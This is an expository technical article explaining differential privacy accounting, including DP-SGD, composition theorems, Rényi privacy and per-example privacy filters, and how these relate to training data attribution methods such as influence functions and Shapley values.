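# Using differential privacy accounting to record how each training step shapes a model

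## What a training step does and what the two fields measure

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much any single record can change the output of an algorithm that processes sensitive data. Researchers in data attribution, a branch of machine learning, estimate how much each training example contributed to a trained model. Both fields concern the effect of one example on a model. Hu (2026), in *Advancing Generative AI via the Science of Data*, writes that attribution measures this effect and privacy limits it. Attribution researchers have adopted some of the methods that privacy researchers use to keep account of training step by step.

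### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts an example. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the training program draws a batch of examples, computes the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the parameters, adds the gradients up and moves the parameters a short way against the sum. In the notation of Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, step t is

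wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), with the sum over all examples z in the batch Bₜ.

Here wₜ stands for the parameters before the step and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the step's size. The term ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) is the per-example gradient: it fixes the direction and size of the change that z contributes at this step. (Most software averages over the batch instead of summing; the division then sits inside ηₜ.)

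The update is a sum, so it can be divided exactly among the examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) defines an example's share of a step as −ηₜ times its gradient. The Pythia language models analysed in the paper took 143,000 steps with 1,024 text sequences in each batch, so a full list of shares for one model would have about 146 million entries. This exact division works only for plain SGD. Developers of language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update using running averages of past gradients. Under Adam, an example's effect on the current step also depends on how earlier batches changed those averages. Nishida and colleagues still assume SGD for their decomposition, and Wang and colleagues likewise use it as a stand-in for Adam.

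The order of the batches matters even for plain SGD. The program computes every gradient in step t at wₜ, which depends on all the earlier batches, so the same sentence gives a different gradient at step 10 than at step 10,000. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two configurations that differed only in the order of two images. One image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

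A random seed usually fixes both the batch order and the starting parameters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though this effect fades quickly as training continues. The differences can affect a model's behavior. In the most extreme case that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports, a Llama-1B model fine-tuned for four epochs on the same data with the same settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed (random sampling of the answers may account for some of that gap). Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that a training run is best thought of as one draw from a probability distribution over models. The dataset determines that distribution,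 but not which model a particular run produces.

### What attribution researchers estimate

The most direct way to define an example's effect is to train once with it and once without it, and compare. This is leave-one-out retraining. If the comparison is of the loss on some held-out query, the effect of z is

loss of the model trained without z − loss of the model trained with z,

which is positive when z helped. (Authors differ on the sign, so scores from two papers can point in opposite directions.)

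Doing this properly takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out test on GPT2-small with a training set of only 1,024 sequences. Measuring the effect of removing 50 of them, one at a time, averaged over 50 seeds, took 2,550 training runs. Within each seed, all the runs shared their starting parameters and batch order, because otherwise the noise between runs could easily be larger than the effect of one sequence.

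Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into deep learning. Instead of deleting z, one reduces its weight in the training loss by an infinitesimal amount and calculates how far the minimum of the loss moves. With the sign chosen so that helpful examples score above zero, the influence of z on a query q is

I(z, q) = ∇ℓ(w*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*, z),

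where w* stands for the final parameters and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient of z is the push that z exerts on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the push into a displacement, which is large in directions where the other examples offer little resistance. The product with the query's gradient turns the displacement into a change in the query's loss. Full removal amounts to a weight reduction of 1/n in a training set of n examples, so I(z, q)/n estimates the leave-one-out effect.

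The derivation needs a strictly convex loss and parameters that are exactly at its minimum. Logistic regression on handwritten digits nearly meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that language models often have loss surfaces that are flat or curve downwards in some directions, that developers rarely train them to convergence, and that the usual fixes to H shift the result away from the leave-one-out effect.

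Sindlinger and colleagues also trained GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences that carried a given grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact itself. Mlodozeniec and colleagues provide some theoretical support for using influence functions by deriving them without assuming convexity, as a limit of differentiating through the training run. In their derivation, the influence function approximates a change in the distribution over trained models, which may be why it is useful on networks that break the original assumptions.

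Leave-one-out has a flaw that more computing power would not fix. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a document, and either copy is enough to teach the model some fact. If one copy is removed, the model still learns the fact from the other, so each copy scores zero even though together they account for everything the model learned about it.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, deals with this by averaging. To compute it, we add the examples one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition, and record how much performance changes when we add z. The value of z is the average change over all possible orders. In the example above, the copy added first gets the full amount and the other gets nothing, so each averages half.

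Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed this as a measure of the value of training data. Its appeal rests on four axioms, which only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Null player: an example that never changes performance, whatever the rest of the data, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Linearity: if performance is a sum of several scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score.
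- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to the total performance.

Ghorbani and Zou listed only the first three and mistakenly wrote that leave-one-out fails to meet them. Leave-one-out satisfies all three but lacks efficiency. Each copy of the duplicated document gets a score of zero, and the two scores do not add up to the effect of the pair.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a separate model on every subset of the data, and the number of subsets doubles with each added example. Wang and colleagues also object that values from retraining describe what an example does for the learning algorithm on average, whereas people mostly want to know about the specific model they are about to deploy. Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the change in loss at each step of a single training run among the training examples.

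### What differential privacy bounds

Privacy researchers start from pairs of neighbouring datasets, which differ in only one record. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three conventions for that difference: one record is added or removed, blanked out, or replaced by another. A guarantee under replacement is roughly twice as strong as the same figure under the other two, so readers need to know the convention before comparing figures. A record can be a single training example or everything one user supplied.

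A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a training algorithm, the output can be the complete set of final parameters. The probabilities are over the algorithm's random choices, with the data held fixed. If ε and δ were both zero, the output could not depend on the data. The term δ allows for failure. In the worst case, an algorithm that satisfies the definition could expose each of n records with probability δ, or δn records on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

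Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, illustrates ε. A respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and use the second flip to determine their answer. They therefore give the true answer three times in four and the false one once in four. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) notes that this ratio of 3 gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1.

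The same ratio limits anyone who studies a trained model and tries to guess whether a certain example was in the training set. When δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the resulting ceiling on the guesser's confidence, which gives these figures:

| ε | Ceiling if the guesser starts at 50% | Ceiling if the guesser starts at 1% |
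| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

Values of ε up to 10, which deep learning researchers commonly accept, still offer some protection, even though the bottom row makes them look close to worthless. The ceilings apply to the most revealing output the algorithm could produce, and such outputs may be rare. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) gives the corresponding limit on error rates. The share of members that a test detects is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker who tolerates one false alarm per 100,000 non-members can detect at most about 3% of the members.

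### A bound and an estimate

A privacy guarantee covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets and compares distributions over random runs. It is an upper limit that is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an example helped or harmed. An influence score is an estimate for one dataset and one query set (the held-out examples or behaviours whose loss the score refers to), and often for a single run. Its sign indicates whether the example helped or harmed, though the estimate may be wrong. Panda and colleagues make much the same distinction when they adapt a statistical test from privacy research to measure influence.

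Knowing one quantity is therefore not enough to determine the other. A small ε, with a suitably small δ, proves that no single example had much effect on the distribution of trained models, but a large ε proves very little, because the worst case may be nothing like the actual data. A low influence score in one run does not guarantee privacy either, because the same example might have mattered a great deal with another seed or in another dataset.

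To obtain the guarantee, developers must change the training itself, usually by switching to DP-SGD, which limits each per-example gradient to a maximum length (the clipping norm) and adds random noise to the sum. This lowers the model's accuracy. Cyffers cites 39.2% accuracy on the ImageNet image benchmark for fully private training at ε = 8, against around 90% without privacy. Estimating influence does not require any change to the training run.

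Mlodozeniec and colleagues close part of the gap between the fields by bringing attribution's treatment of randomness nearer to that of privacy. They define a distributional influence, which compares the spread of results over many runs with and without an example. This catches effects that an average hides. Panda and colleagues describe two suspect training examples. Deleting the first raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while deleting the second raises it by 1%, but only in one run out of ten. The average gains are equal, yet a developer who can retrain only once should delete the first, and one who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second. However, these measures still concern one actual dataset and don't cover the worst case.

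Recording such effects during training has a precedent in privacy software. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) introduced a "privacy ledger", a log of how the program sampled each batch and of the clipping norm and noise it applied. A separate program computes ε from the log afterwards, and can recompute it if somebody proves a tighter bound. The ledger has entries for steps but not for individual examples, which is enough for a guarantee that is the same for every example.

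For attribution, a ledger has to give each example a running total and an entry for every step that used it. Each entry might be a privacy loss, which measures how much the distribution of outputs would change without the example. Or it might be a credit, which is the part of a change in the query set's loss that the method assigns to the example. A credit is positive when the example lowered the loss.

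Attribution researchers have borrowed two things from privacy research. The first is composition theorems, which bound the privacy loss of many steps from bounds on each. Panda and colleagues borrowed this idea when they proved a composition rule for their own measure of influence. The second is a way to compute the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient. Private training needs these lengths for clipping, and Wang and colleagues adapted one such technique, "ghost clipping", to compute credits with little extra computation. Their credits also add up over the steps of a run, but this follows from the linearity axiom of the Shapley value, not from a privacy theorem. Ghost clipping makes the credits faster to compute but adds no guarantee to them.

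## Adding up privacy loss over training steps, 2006 to 2021

A bound on a single training step is of little use by itself, because a run may use the same example in hundreds of steps. Private training runs typically take 1,000 to 300,000 steps, according to *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021). Since Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, researchers have proved a series of composition theorems, and the later ones give smaller bounds on the total privacy loss for the same run.

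### From addition to square-root growth

The simplest rule, basic composition, is to add the εs. If k algorithms run on the same data and each is ε-differentially private, publishing all k outputs is kε-differentially private. Any δs add up too. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives a short proof. When the algorithms run independently, the probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Removing a record changes each factor by at most e^ε, so the product changes by at most e^(kε).

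No bound smaller than kε holds for every possible output, but the outputs that reach kε are extremely rare. Steinke gives the example of releasing k statistics, each with its own random noise. In the worst case, the probability ratio reaches its maximum only if all k noise terms are positive. With 100 statistics, that happens less than once in 10³⁰ releases. An analyst who accepts a small failure probability δ can ignore such cases and prove a much better bound for the rest.

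To do so, we need the privacy loss at a particular output y:

ln( P[A(D) = y] / P[A(D′) = y] ).

This is the strength of the evidence that y provides about which of the two datasets the algorithm used. Since y is random, the loss is random too, and sometimes it is negative because the noise has made the wrong dataset look more likely. In a step with ε = 0.1 the loss can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, but its average is at most ε²/2, or 0.005. Over k steps these averages add up to at most kε²/2. The random part partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of k. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem, which in Steinke's version gives

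ε_total = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For steps with ε = 0.1 and a final δ of one in a million, the two rules compare as follows:

| Steps | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 102.6 |

Plain addition still gives a better bound for ten steps. Over many steps, the term kε²/2, which grows in proportion to the number of steps k, eventually exceeds the square-root term, so the total grows with the square root of k only while the loss per step is small.

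*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) tightened the bound for k steps with the same ε and δ. Murtagh and Vadhan later showed that computing the best possible total for steps with different parameters is #P-complete, so a fast exact method is very unlikely. This is a serious obstacle when only ε and δ are known for each step, but in private training the developer knows much more because they choose the noise.

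### DP-SGD

According to the history in Ponomareva and colleagues, Song and colleagues introduced differentially private SGD in 2013 for linear classifiers. Bassily and colleagues improved the bound in 2014 by taking the random choice of batches into account. The version now in general use comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, who made it work for neural networks. Its settings are a sampling probability q, a clipping norm C and a noise level σ. Each step goes as follows:

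1. Go through the N training examples and put each into the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the per-example gradient g of every example in the batch.
3. Clip it: replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), which leaves short gradients alone and shrinks long ones to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
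5. Divide by the expected batch size qN and move the parameters against the result, as in ordinary SGD.

A neural network's gradients can be arbitrarily long, so without clipping, one example could shift the sum by any amount. With clipping, adding or removing an example moves the sum by at most C. Replacing an example can move it by up to 2C, since the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions.

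Because one example can shift the sum only by a limited amount, adding noise limits how much that example changes the probabilities of different sums. If the sum moves by C and the noise has a standard deviation of 10C, nearly every noisy sum that is likely with the example is also likely without it. The noise scales with C, so the bound depends on the ratio σ and not on C itself. C still affects accuracy, because a low C can greatly change the average gradient's direction and a high C adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. On handwritten digits, their network reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, compared with 98.3% for a similar network without privacy.

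Random sampling reduces the privacy loss of each step, because an example outside the batch has no direct effect on the step and an observer doesn't know which examples the program picked. For small ε, the loss of a step is roughly proportional to the sampling rate q.

### Why the losses of successive steps add up

The proof of basic composition above assumed independent algorithms, but each training step depends on the steps before it. Once a run has used an example z, its parameters differ from those of a run without z, so all the other examples produce different gradients too. It isn't obvious that a bound on z's own clipped gradient can account for these indirect effects.

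Privacy loss can be added up over steps because the theorem compares how likely one possible history of parameters, w₀, w₁, …, w_T, is with and without z, rather than comparing two runs that have drifted apart. The probability of a history is a product with one factor per step, each conditional on the parameters at that point, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is a sum with one term per step. In the term for step t, both datasets start from the same wₜ, so every example except z gives the same gradient, and the only difference is the clipped gradient of z.

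The size of that difference depends on wₜ, which depends on all the earlier steps. Mironov (2017) handles this in *Rényi Differential Privacy* by working backwards from the last step. The bound on that step holds for every possible starting point, so he can factor it out as a constant, then do the same for each earlier step.

The comparison makes sense only if the same history is possible with both datasets. Gaussian noise guarantees this because it gives every possible noisy sum a positive probability density, whatever the sum was before the noise was added.

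Calculations on an algorithm's output, known as post-processing, cannot raise the privacy loss as long as they do not use the data again. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that the formal output of DP-SGD is the whole sequence of noisy gradients. The final parameters and the model's answers are both functions of that sequence, so they count as post-processing. When several sequences lead to the same result, the probability ratio for that result is an average of the ratios for the separate sequences, so it cannot be above the largest or below the smallest of them.

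Post-processing also solves the problem that Adam's running averages cause in attribution. The private version computes those averages from gradients that already contain noise, so they add no privacy loss. The total privacy loss bounds the difference between the distributions of final models, so it also covers z's indirect effects, such as a change in what the model learns from later batches. But it doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones.

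### The moments accountant and Rényi differential privacy

Abadi and colleagues obtained a tighter bound than advanced composition gives by using what they knew about the noise. Their moments accountant is a program that tracks the exponential moments of the privacy loss. For a given λ, it computes ln E[exp(λ × loss)] for each step, taking the worst case over neighbouring datasets and earlier histories, and adds the results. It then uses a standard inequality to bound the probability of a large total loss, and reports the best result from a range of λ values (up to 32 in their experiments).

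For a run with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, at δ = 0.00001, advanced composition gives ε = 9.34 after 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data, while the moments accountant gives 1.26. After 40,000 steps, the figures are 24.22 and 2.55. Most of the protection comes from sampling. If every example took part in all 10,000 steps with the same noise, ε would be above 400.

Mironov turned the same idea into a definition of privacy. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between two distributions P and Q is

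D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_{x∼Q}[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ].

Here P and Q are the algorithm's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets. The order determines how much weight the rare, highly revealing outputs receive. Near α = 1 the divergence is the average privacy loss, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the worst-case loss that pure ε-differential privacy limits. An algorithm is (α, r)-Rényi differentially private if the divergence is at most r for all neighbouring datasets. Three of Mironov's results are enough to account for a training run without sampling:

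- A step with noise of σ times the clipping norm has a Rényi loss of at most α/(2σ²).
- Rényi losses of the same order add up over steps, even when later steps depend on earlier results.
- A total of r at order α implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), for any δ between 0 and 1.

*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) gives machine-checkable proofs of the composition rule, the Gaussian bound and the conversion.

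### A run of 100 steps

Suppose that every example takes part in each of 100 steps and that the noise is 10 times the clipping norm. One step costs α/(2 × 10²) = 0.005α, so the run costs 0.5α. With δ = 0.00001, ln(1/δ) is about 11.5, and the conversion gives

ε = 0.5α + 11.5/(α − 1).

This holds for every α above 1, so we can choose the α that gives the smallest ε. At α = 2, ε is 12.5, and at α = 10 it is 6.3. The smallest ε is about 5.3, at α ≈ 5.8. Neighbouring datasets here differ by the addition or removal of one example. If one example is replaced instead, the possible shift doubles, the Rényi total quadruples to 2α, and the smallest ε rises to about 11.6.

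The same run gets very different totals from the different rules:

| Rule | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
| --- | --- |
| Basic composition | about 45 |
| Advanced composition | about 33 |
| Rényi composition | 5.3 |
| Exact formula for Gaussian noise | 4.4 |

Basic and advanced composition give loose bounds because they reduce each step to a single pair of ε and δ before combining the steps. A Gaussian step satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, and, as Mironov points out, picking one discards information about the rest. Rényi composition keeps a curve for each step and loses a little precision only when the total is converted to ε and δ. The exact formula exists because the privacy loss of a Gaussian step is itself Gaussian. One hundred steps with noise of 10 times the clipping norm are therefore equivalent to one step with noise equal to the clipping norm.

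With the same noise, the total ε would be much lower, about 0.5, if each example took part in only one of the 100 steps. When a fixed rule divides the data into separate batches, the total privacy loss is the largest loss for any batch instead of the sum. Ponomareva and colleagues call this parallel composition. The total therefore depends as much on how many times training uses each example as on the length of the run.

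### Numerical accountants

With random sampling there is no such simple formula, because each step's output follows a mixture of two Gaussians, one for when z is in the batch and one for when it isn't. But the steps' privacy losses still add up as random variables, so a computer can work out the distribution of their sum. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) does this by dividing the range of possible losses into a fine grid and combining the steps with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for adding independent random quantities. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extends the method to steps with different settings. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) keeps exact formulas during training and approximates only when computing ε or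 δ.

Gopi and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for long runs, with a running time that grows roughly with the square root of k for k identical steps. It returns upper and lower limits on ε that are nearly equal. In their test case, with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, Rényi accounting substantially overestimated ε. An accountant based on the central limit theorem, which treats the total loss as exactly Gaussian, substantially underestimated it. The underestimate is the more serious fault because the developer would be promising more protection than the training provides. Gopi and colleagues also note that when better accounting cuts ε from 2 to 1, it can allow four times as many passes through the data for the same privacy budget.

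### What happens without noise

In the 100-step example, noise with a standard deviation of σ times the clipping norm gives a Rényi total of 50α/σ². The resulting ε is 5.3 at σ = 10, about 98 at σ = 1, and about 5,500 at σ = 0.1. Under the exact formula, ε also grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the growth is not caused by a loose bound.

The total privacy loss is infinite at σ = 0. Ordinary SGD can reach only one next set of parameters from given parameters and a given batch. If z is in the batch and its gradient is not zero, removing it leads to a different set. Each outcome then has zero probability in the other case, so the logarithm of the probability ratio is infinite. Mironov notes that a finite Rényi loss requires practically every outcome possible with one dataset to be possible with its neighbours.

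The randomness in ordinary training is not enough to give a useful privacy guarantee. Random starting parameters don't help, because the theorem allows for an observer who sees the parameters before and after each step. Random batches help little, because whenever a batch includes z, the run can take a step that would have been impossible without z. Counting these cases as failures would require a δ about as large as the chance that training ever uses z, which is usually close to 1.

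Without noise, the privacy loss is infinite whether z moves one parameter by a billionth or ruins the model, because in both cases a perfect observer could tell the two datasets apart. The noiseless total is therefore useless for ranking examples by their effect.

### Conditions for borrowing the theorem

These totals apply to a training record only if each example's gradient has a known maximum length. Many developers already clip gradients in ordinary training but, as Abadi and colleagues mention, usually after averaging over the batch. This limits the length of the update but not how much any one example contributes to it. A single extreme gradient could still determine the update's direction, so the noise would have to hide a shift as large as the update itself.

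The training must also include real noise of a known size. A calculation that assumes noise the training didn't include would describe a different training run. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on 5,000 images, using all of them in every step as in the example above. With plain gradient descent, heavy noise kept the curvature of the loss surface from rising as it does in ordinary training. The record of a private run therefore describes a different model from the one ordinary training would have produced.

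Developers most often break the condition on sampling. The discount for sampling depends on the program picking each example independently at each step, which is called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, which makes the batches depend on one another, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out. Abadi and colleagues shuffled in practice but assumed independent picks in their analysis. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the real guarantee under shuffling can be substantially weaker than the reported one. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to many passes through the data and introduced a way to do Poisson sampling at scale. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*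 (2026) reports that many large implementations still shuffle for efficiency.

A developer who shuffles the data can get a valid total by counting one step per pass for each example, without the reduction in privacy loss that random sampling provides. For Abadi and colleagues' run with 100 passes and σ = 4, this gives an ε of about 15 instead of 1.26. Ponomareva and colleagues describe another option, DP-FTRL, a family of algorithms that add correlated noise, so that some of the noise in one step cancels noise from earlier steps. DP-FTRL works with data in any order as long as each example appears a limited number of times.

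The advanced composition theorems also require the developer to fix the privacy parameters of every step before training starts. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction with almost no increase in ε. This matters for anyone who wants to calculate each example's privacy loss from the gradients it turns out to have during training.

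## A separate running total for each example, 2017 to 2022

The totals calculated so far hold for every possible example in every possible dataset, so all the examples in a run share one ε. A ledger that tells examples apart needs a privacy loss for each of them. Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, defined such a loss by fixing both the dataset and the example. (This is Yu-Xiang Wang, who did not work on In-Run Data Shapley.) The usual inequality then has to hold only between the algorithm's outputs on the dataset Z and its outputs on Z with the example z added. This makes ε a function of Z and z, and its largest value over all pairs is the standard ε. There is also an intermediate definition:

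| Notion | Dataset | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard differential privacy | Worst case | Worst case |
| Individual or personalised privacy | Worst case | Fixed |
| Per-instance privacy | Fixed | Fixed |

Wang illustrates the difference with a census bureau that publishes a township's average household income with added noise. The standard guarantee is very weak because it has to cover the possibility that the richest person on earth lives there, which would move the average by far more than the noise. That person doesn't live there, and the privacy losses of the actual residents may be small.

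Wang derived an explicit formula for the per-instance privacy loss of models that are trained to a minimum of the loss and then have noise added to their final parameters. Adding or removing an example z shifts the minimum by H⁻¹ times the gradient of the loss on z, up to sign, where H is the Hessian of the summed loss averaged along the line between the old and new minima. This is the same shift as in Koh and Liang's influence function, except that averaging the Hessian makes it exact. The privacy loss depends on the length of the shift relative to the noise, not on how the shift changes the loss on a query.

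In linear regression with suitably shaped noise, the length is the product of the error that a model fitted without z makes on z and the square root of z's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are compared with the rest of the data. In Wang's simulation, the people in the dataset had more than ten times the protection that the standard analysis indicated.

### Losses that depend on the run

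Wang's composition rule adds up per-instance losses across steps but, like the advanced composition theorems, requires those losses to be fixed in advance. In DP-SGD, the loss of z at step t depends on the length of its gradient, which is unknown until the run reaches wₜ. Beforehand, a developer can safely assume only that the length is the clipping norm, which gives every example the worst-case total again.

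A sum of losses measured during training depends on the random outcome of the run, so turning it into a guarantee requires a different theorem. Feldman and Zrnic (2020) proved one in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*. They showed that if the Rényi losses of the steps add up to at most a budget B in every possible run, then the whole training process has a Rényi loss of at most B.

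In their proof, Feldman and Zrnic track the ratio between the probabilities of the history so far with and without z, raised to the power α. The history before step t determines that step's Rényi loss ρₜ, and the step multiplies the powered ratio by at most e^((α−1)ρₜ) on average over its noise. They divide the powered ratio by e^((α−1)R), where R is the sum of the losses so far. Each step multiplies this divisor by e^((α−1)ρₜ), so the quotient starts at 1 and its average never rises (a process called a supermartingale). Since R never exceeds B, the average powered ratio at the end is at most e^((α−1)B), which means the Rényi loss is at most B.

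This result needed proof, because the same approach fails for some other measures of privacy. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that adaptive losses can be added up with no extra privacy loss for pure, Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy, but not in general for the full loss distributions that numerical accountants use. With those distributions, someone who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers can push the true loss over the budget, although for a budget in ε and δ the excess is limited to a polylogarithmic factor.

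Privacy also depends on what information is used to decide when to stop. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) point out in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* that some natural rules fail to preserve privacy when they stop according to the realised privacy loss, which depends on the noisy outputs themselves. Feldman and Zrnic avoid this problem because ρₜ depends on the gradient's length and the noise level, but not on the noise later drawn in that step.

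### Dropping an example when its budget runs out

A rule that halts a computation before its total passes a budget is a privacy filter, a concept that Rogers and colleagues introduced in 2016. Feldman and Zrnic give every example its own filter. When all examples take part in every step and the noise has a standard deviation of σC, the loss of z at step t is

ρₜ(z) = α‖gₜ(z)‖² / (2σ²C²),

where gₜ(z) is the clipped gradient. The program keeps a sum of squared gradient lengths for each example. When an example's budget is nearly spent, the program shortens its gradient to fit what is left, and after that it leaves the example out while training continues on the others.

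In the 100-step example from the previous section, the noise was 10 times the clipping norm and the total was 0.5α. With the same formula we can give different examples different totals:

| Length of the example's gradient | Rényi total | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clipping norm at every step | 0.5α | 5.3 |
| Half the clipping norm at every step | 0.125α | 2.5 |
| The clipping norm for 20 steps, then a tenth of it | 0.104α | 2.3 |
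| A tenth of the clipping norm at every step | 0.005α | 0.5 |

Because the lengths are squared, an example whose gradient length is half the clipping norm uses only a quarter of the budget. The third row could describe an example that the model learns quickly, since the first 20 steps account for 96% of its total.

With a budget of 0.5α, the filter would let the example in the second row take part in another 300 steps. The formal guarantee is still an ε of 5.3 for every example, because the filter ensures only that no example's total exceeds the common budget. The 2.5 describes what that example has used so far.

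The decision to drop z must depend on the rest of the data only through the noisy results already released. If each example's privacy loss depended on the whole dataset, as in Wang's definition, removing z would change the other examples' totals and when they drop out, so later steps could still reveal something about z after it was dropped. Feldman and Zrnic therefore use the individual definition, which fixes the example and takes the worst possible dataset. For a noisy sum of gradients, the two definitions give the same number, because z shifts the sum by its own clipped gradient whatever the other examples are.

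They tested the filter on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by running extra steps with the examples that still had privacy budget left. With well-tuned settings, accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 93.6% at ε = 0.3 and did not change at ε = 1. With a clipping norm 1.5 times too large, it rose from 84.5% to 92.3% at ε = 0.3. The gain with tuned settings was probably small because the filter first drops the examples with the longest gradients, which are often the ones the model still gets wrong. The remaining examples have budget left because the model has little more to learn from them.

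Feldman and Zrnic also describe a way to track the loss without dropping any examples. The program gives each example a filter with a small budget Δ and starts a new filter whenever the old one is full. By the time an example has filled m filters, its privacy loss is at most mΔ. A large Δ makes the record coarse, while a small one wastes more budget at restarts.

The filter is also used outside model training. *Private-RAG* (2025), which is about answering many queries with a language model while protecting private data, cites a 2022 extension of the filter to Gaussian differential privacy by Koskela and colleagues.

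### Keeping the account during DP-SGD

Individual accounting takes more computation when batches are random. An observer doesn't know whether the program picked z at a given step, so z loses some privacy even when it is not in the batch. The program therefore needs the gradient length of every example at every step, not just those in the batch. Feldman and Zrnic note that SGD with individual accounting takes at least as much computation as using the full dataset at each step, and they used the full dataset in their experiments.

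Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, made the account affordable by estimating most of the lengths. Their algorithm runs alongside DP-SGD and gives each example two stored values: a gradient length, initially set to the clipping norm C, and a Rényi total for each order α, initially zero. Each step then goes as follows:

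1. If the step number is a multiple of K, compute the gradient length of every example in the dataset at the current parameters. Store that length, or C if the length is greater. At other steps, keep the old value.
2. After each refresh, round the stored lengths to the nearest multiple of r, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.01C.
3. For each distinct length, compute the Rényi loss of the step under random sampling, with that length in place of C.
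4. Add the result to the total of each example with that length.
5. Carry out the DP-SGD step as usual, clipping to C.

After the last step, the program converts each total to an ε with Mironov's formula. The update itself doesn't change, so the worst-case guarantee stays the same.

Rounding saves time because the third step needs a separate numerical calculation for each distinct length. Yu and colleagues timed these calculations for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with one refresh per pass. Without rounding, about 10 million calculations were needed, and they took more than 7 hours on five processor cores. With rounding, there were only 100 possible lengths, and the calculations took less than 3 seconds.

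These times don't include computing the gradient lengths. Yu and colleagues refreshed the lengths three times per pass in their main experiments, so the program computed about four times as many per-example gradients as training alone required.

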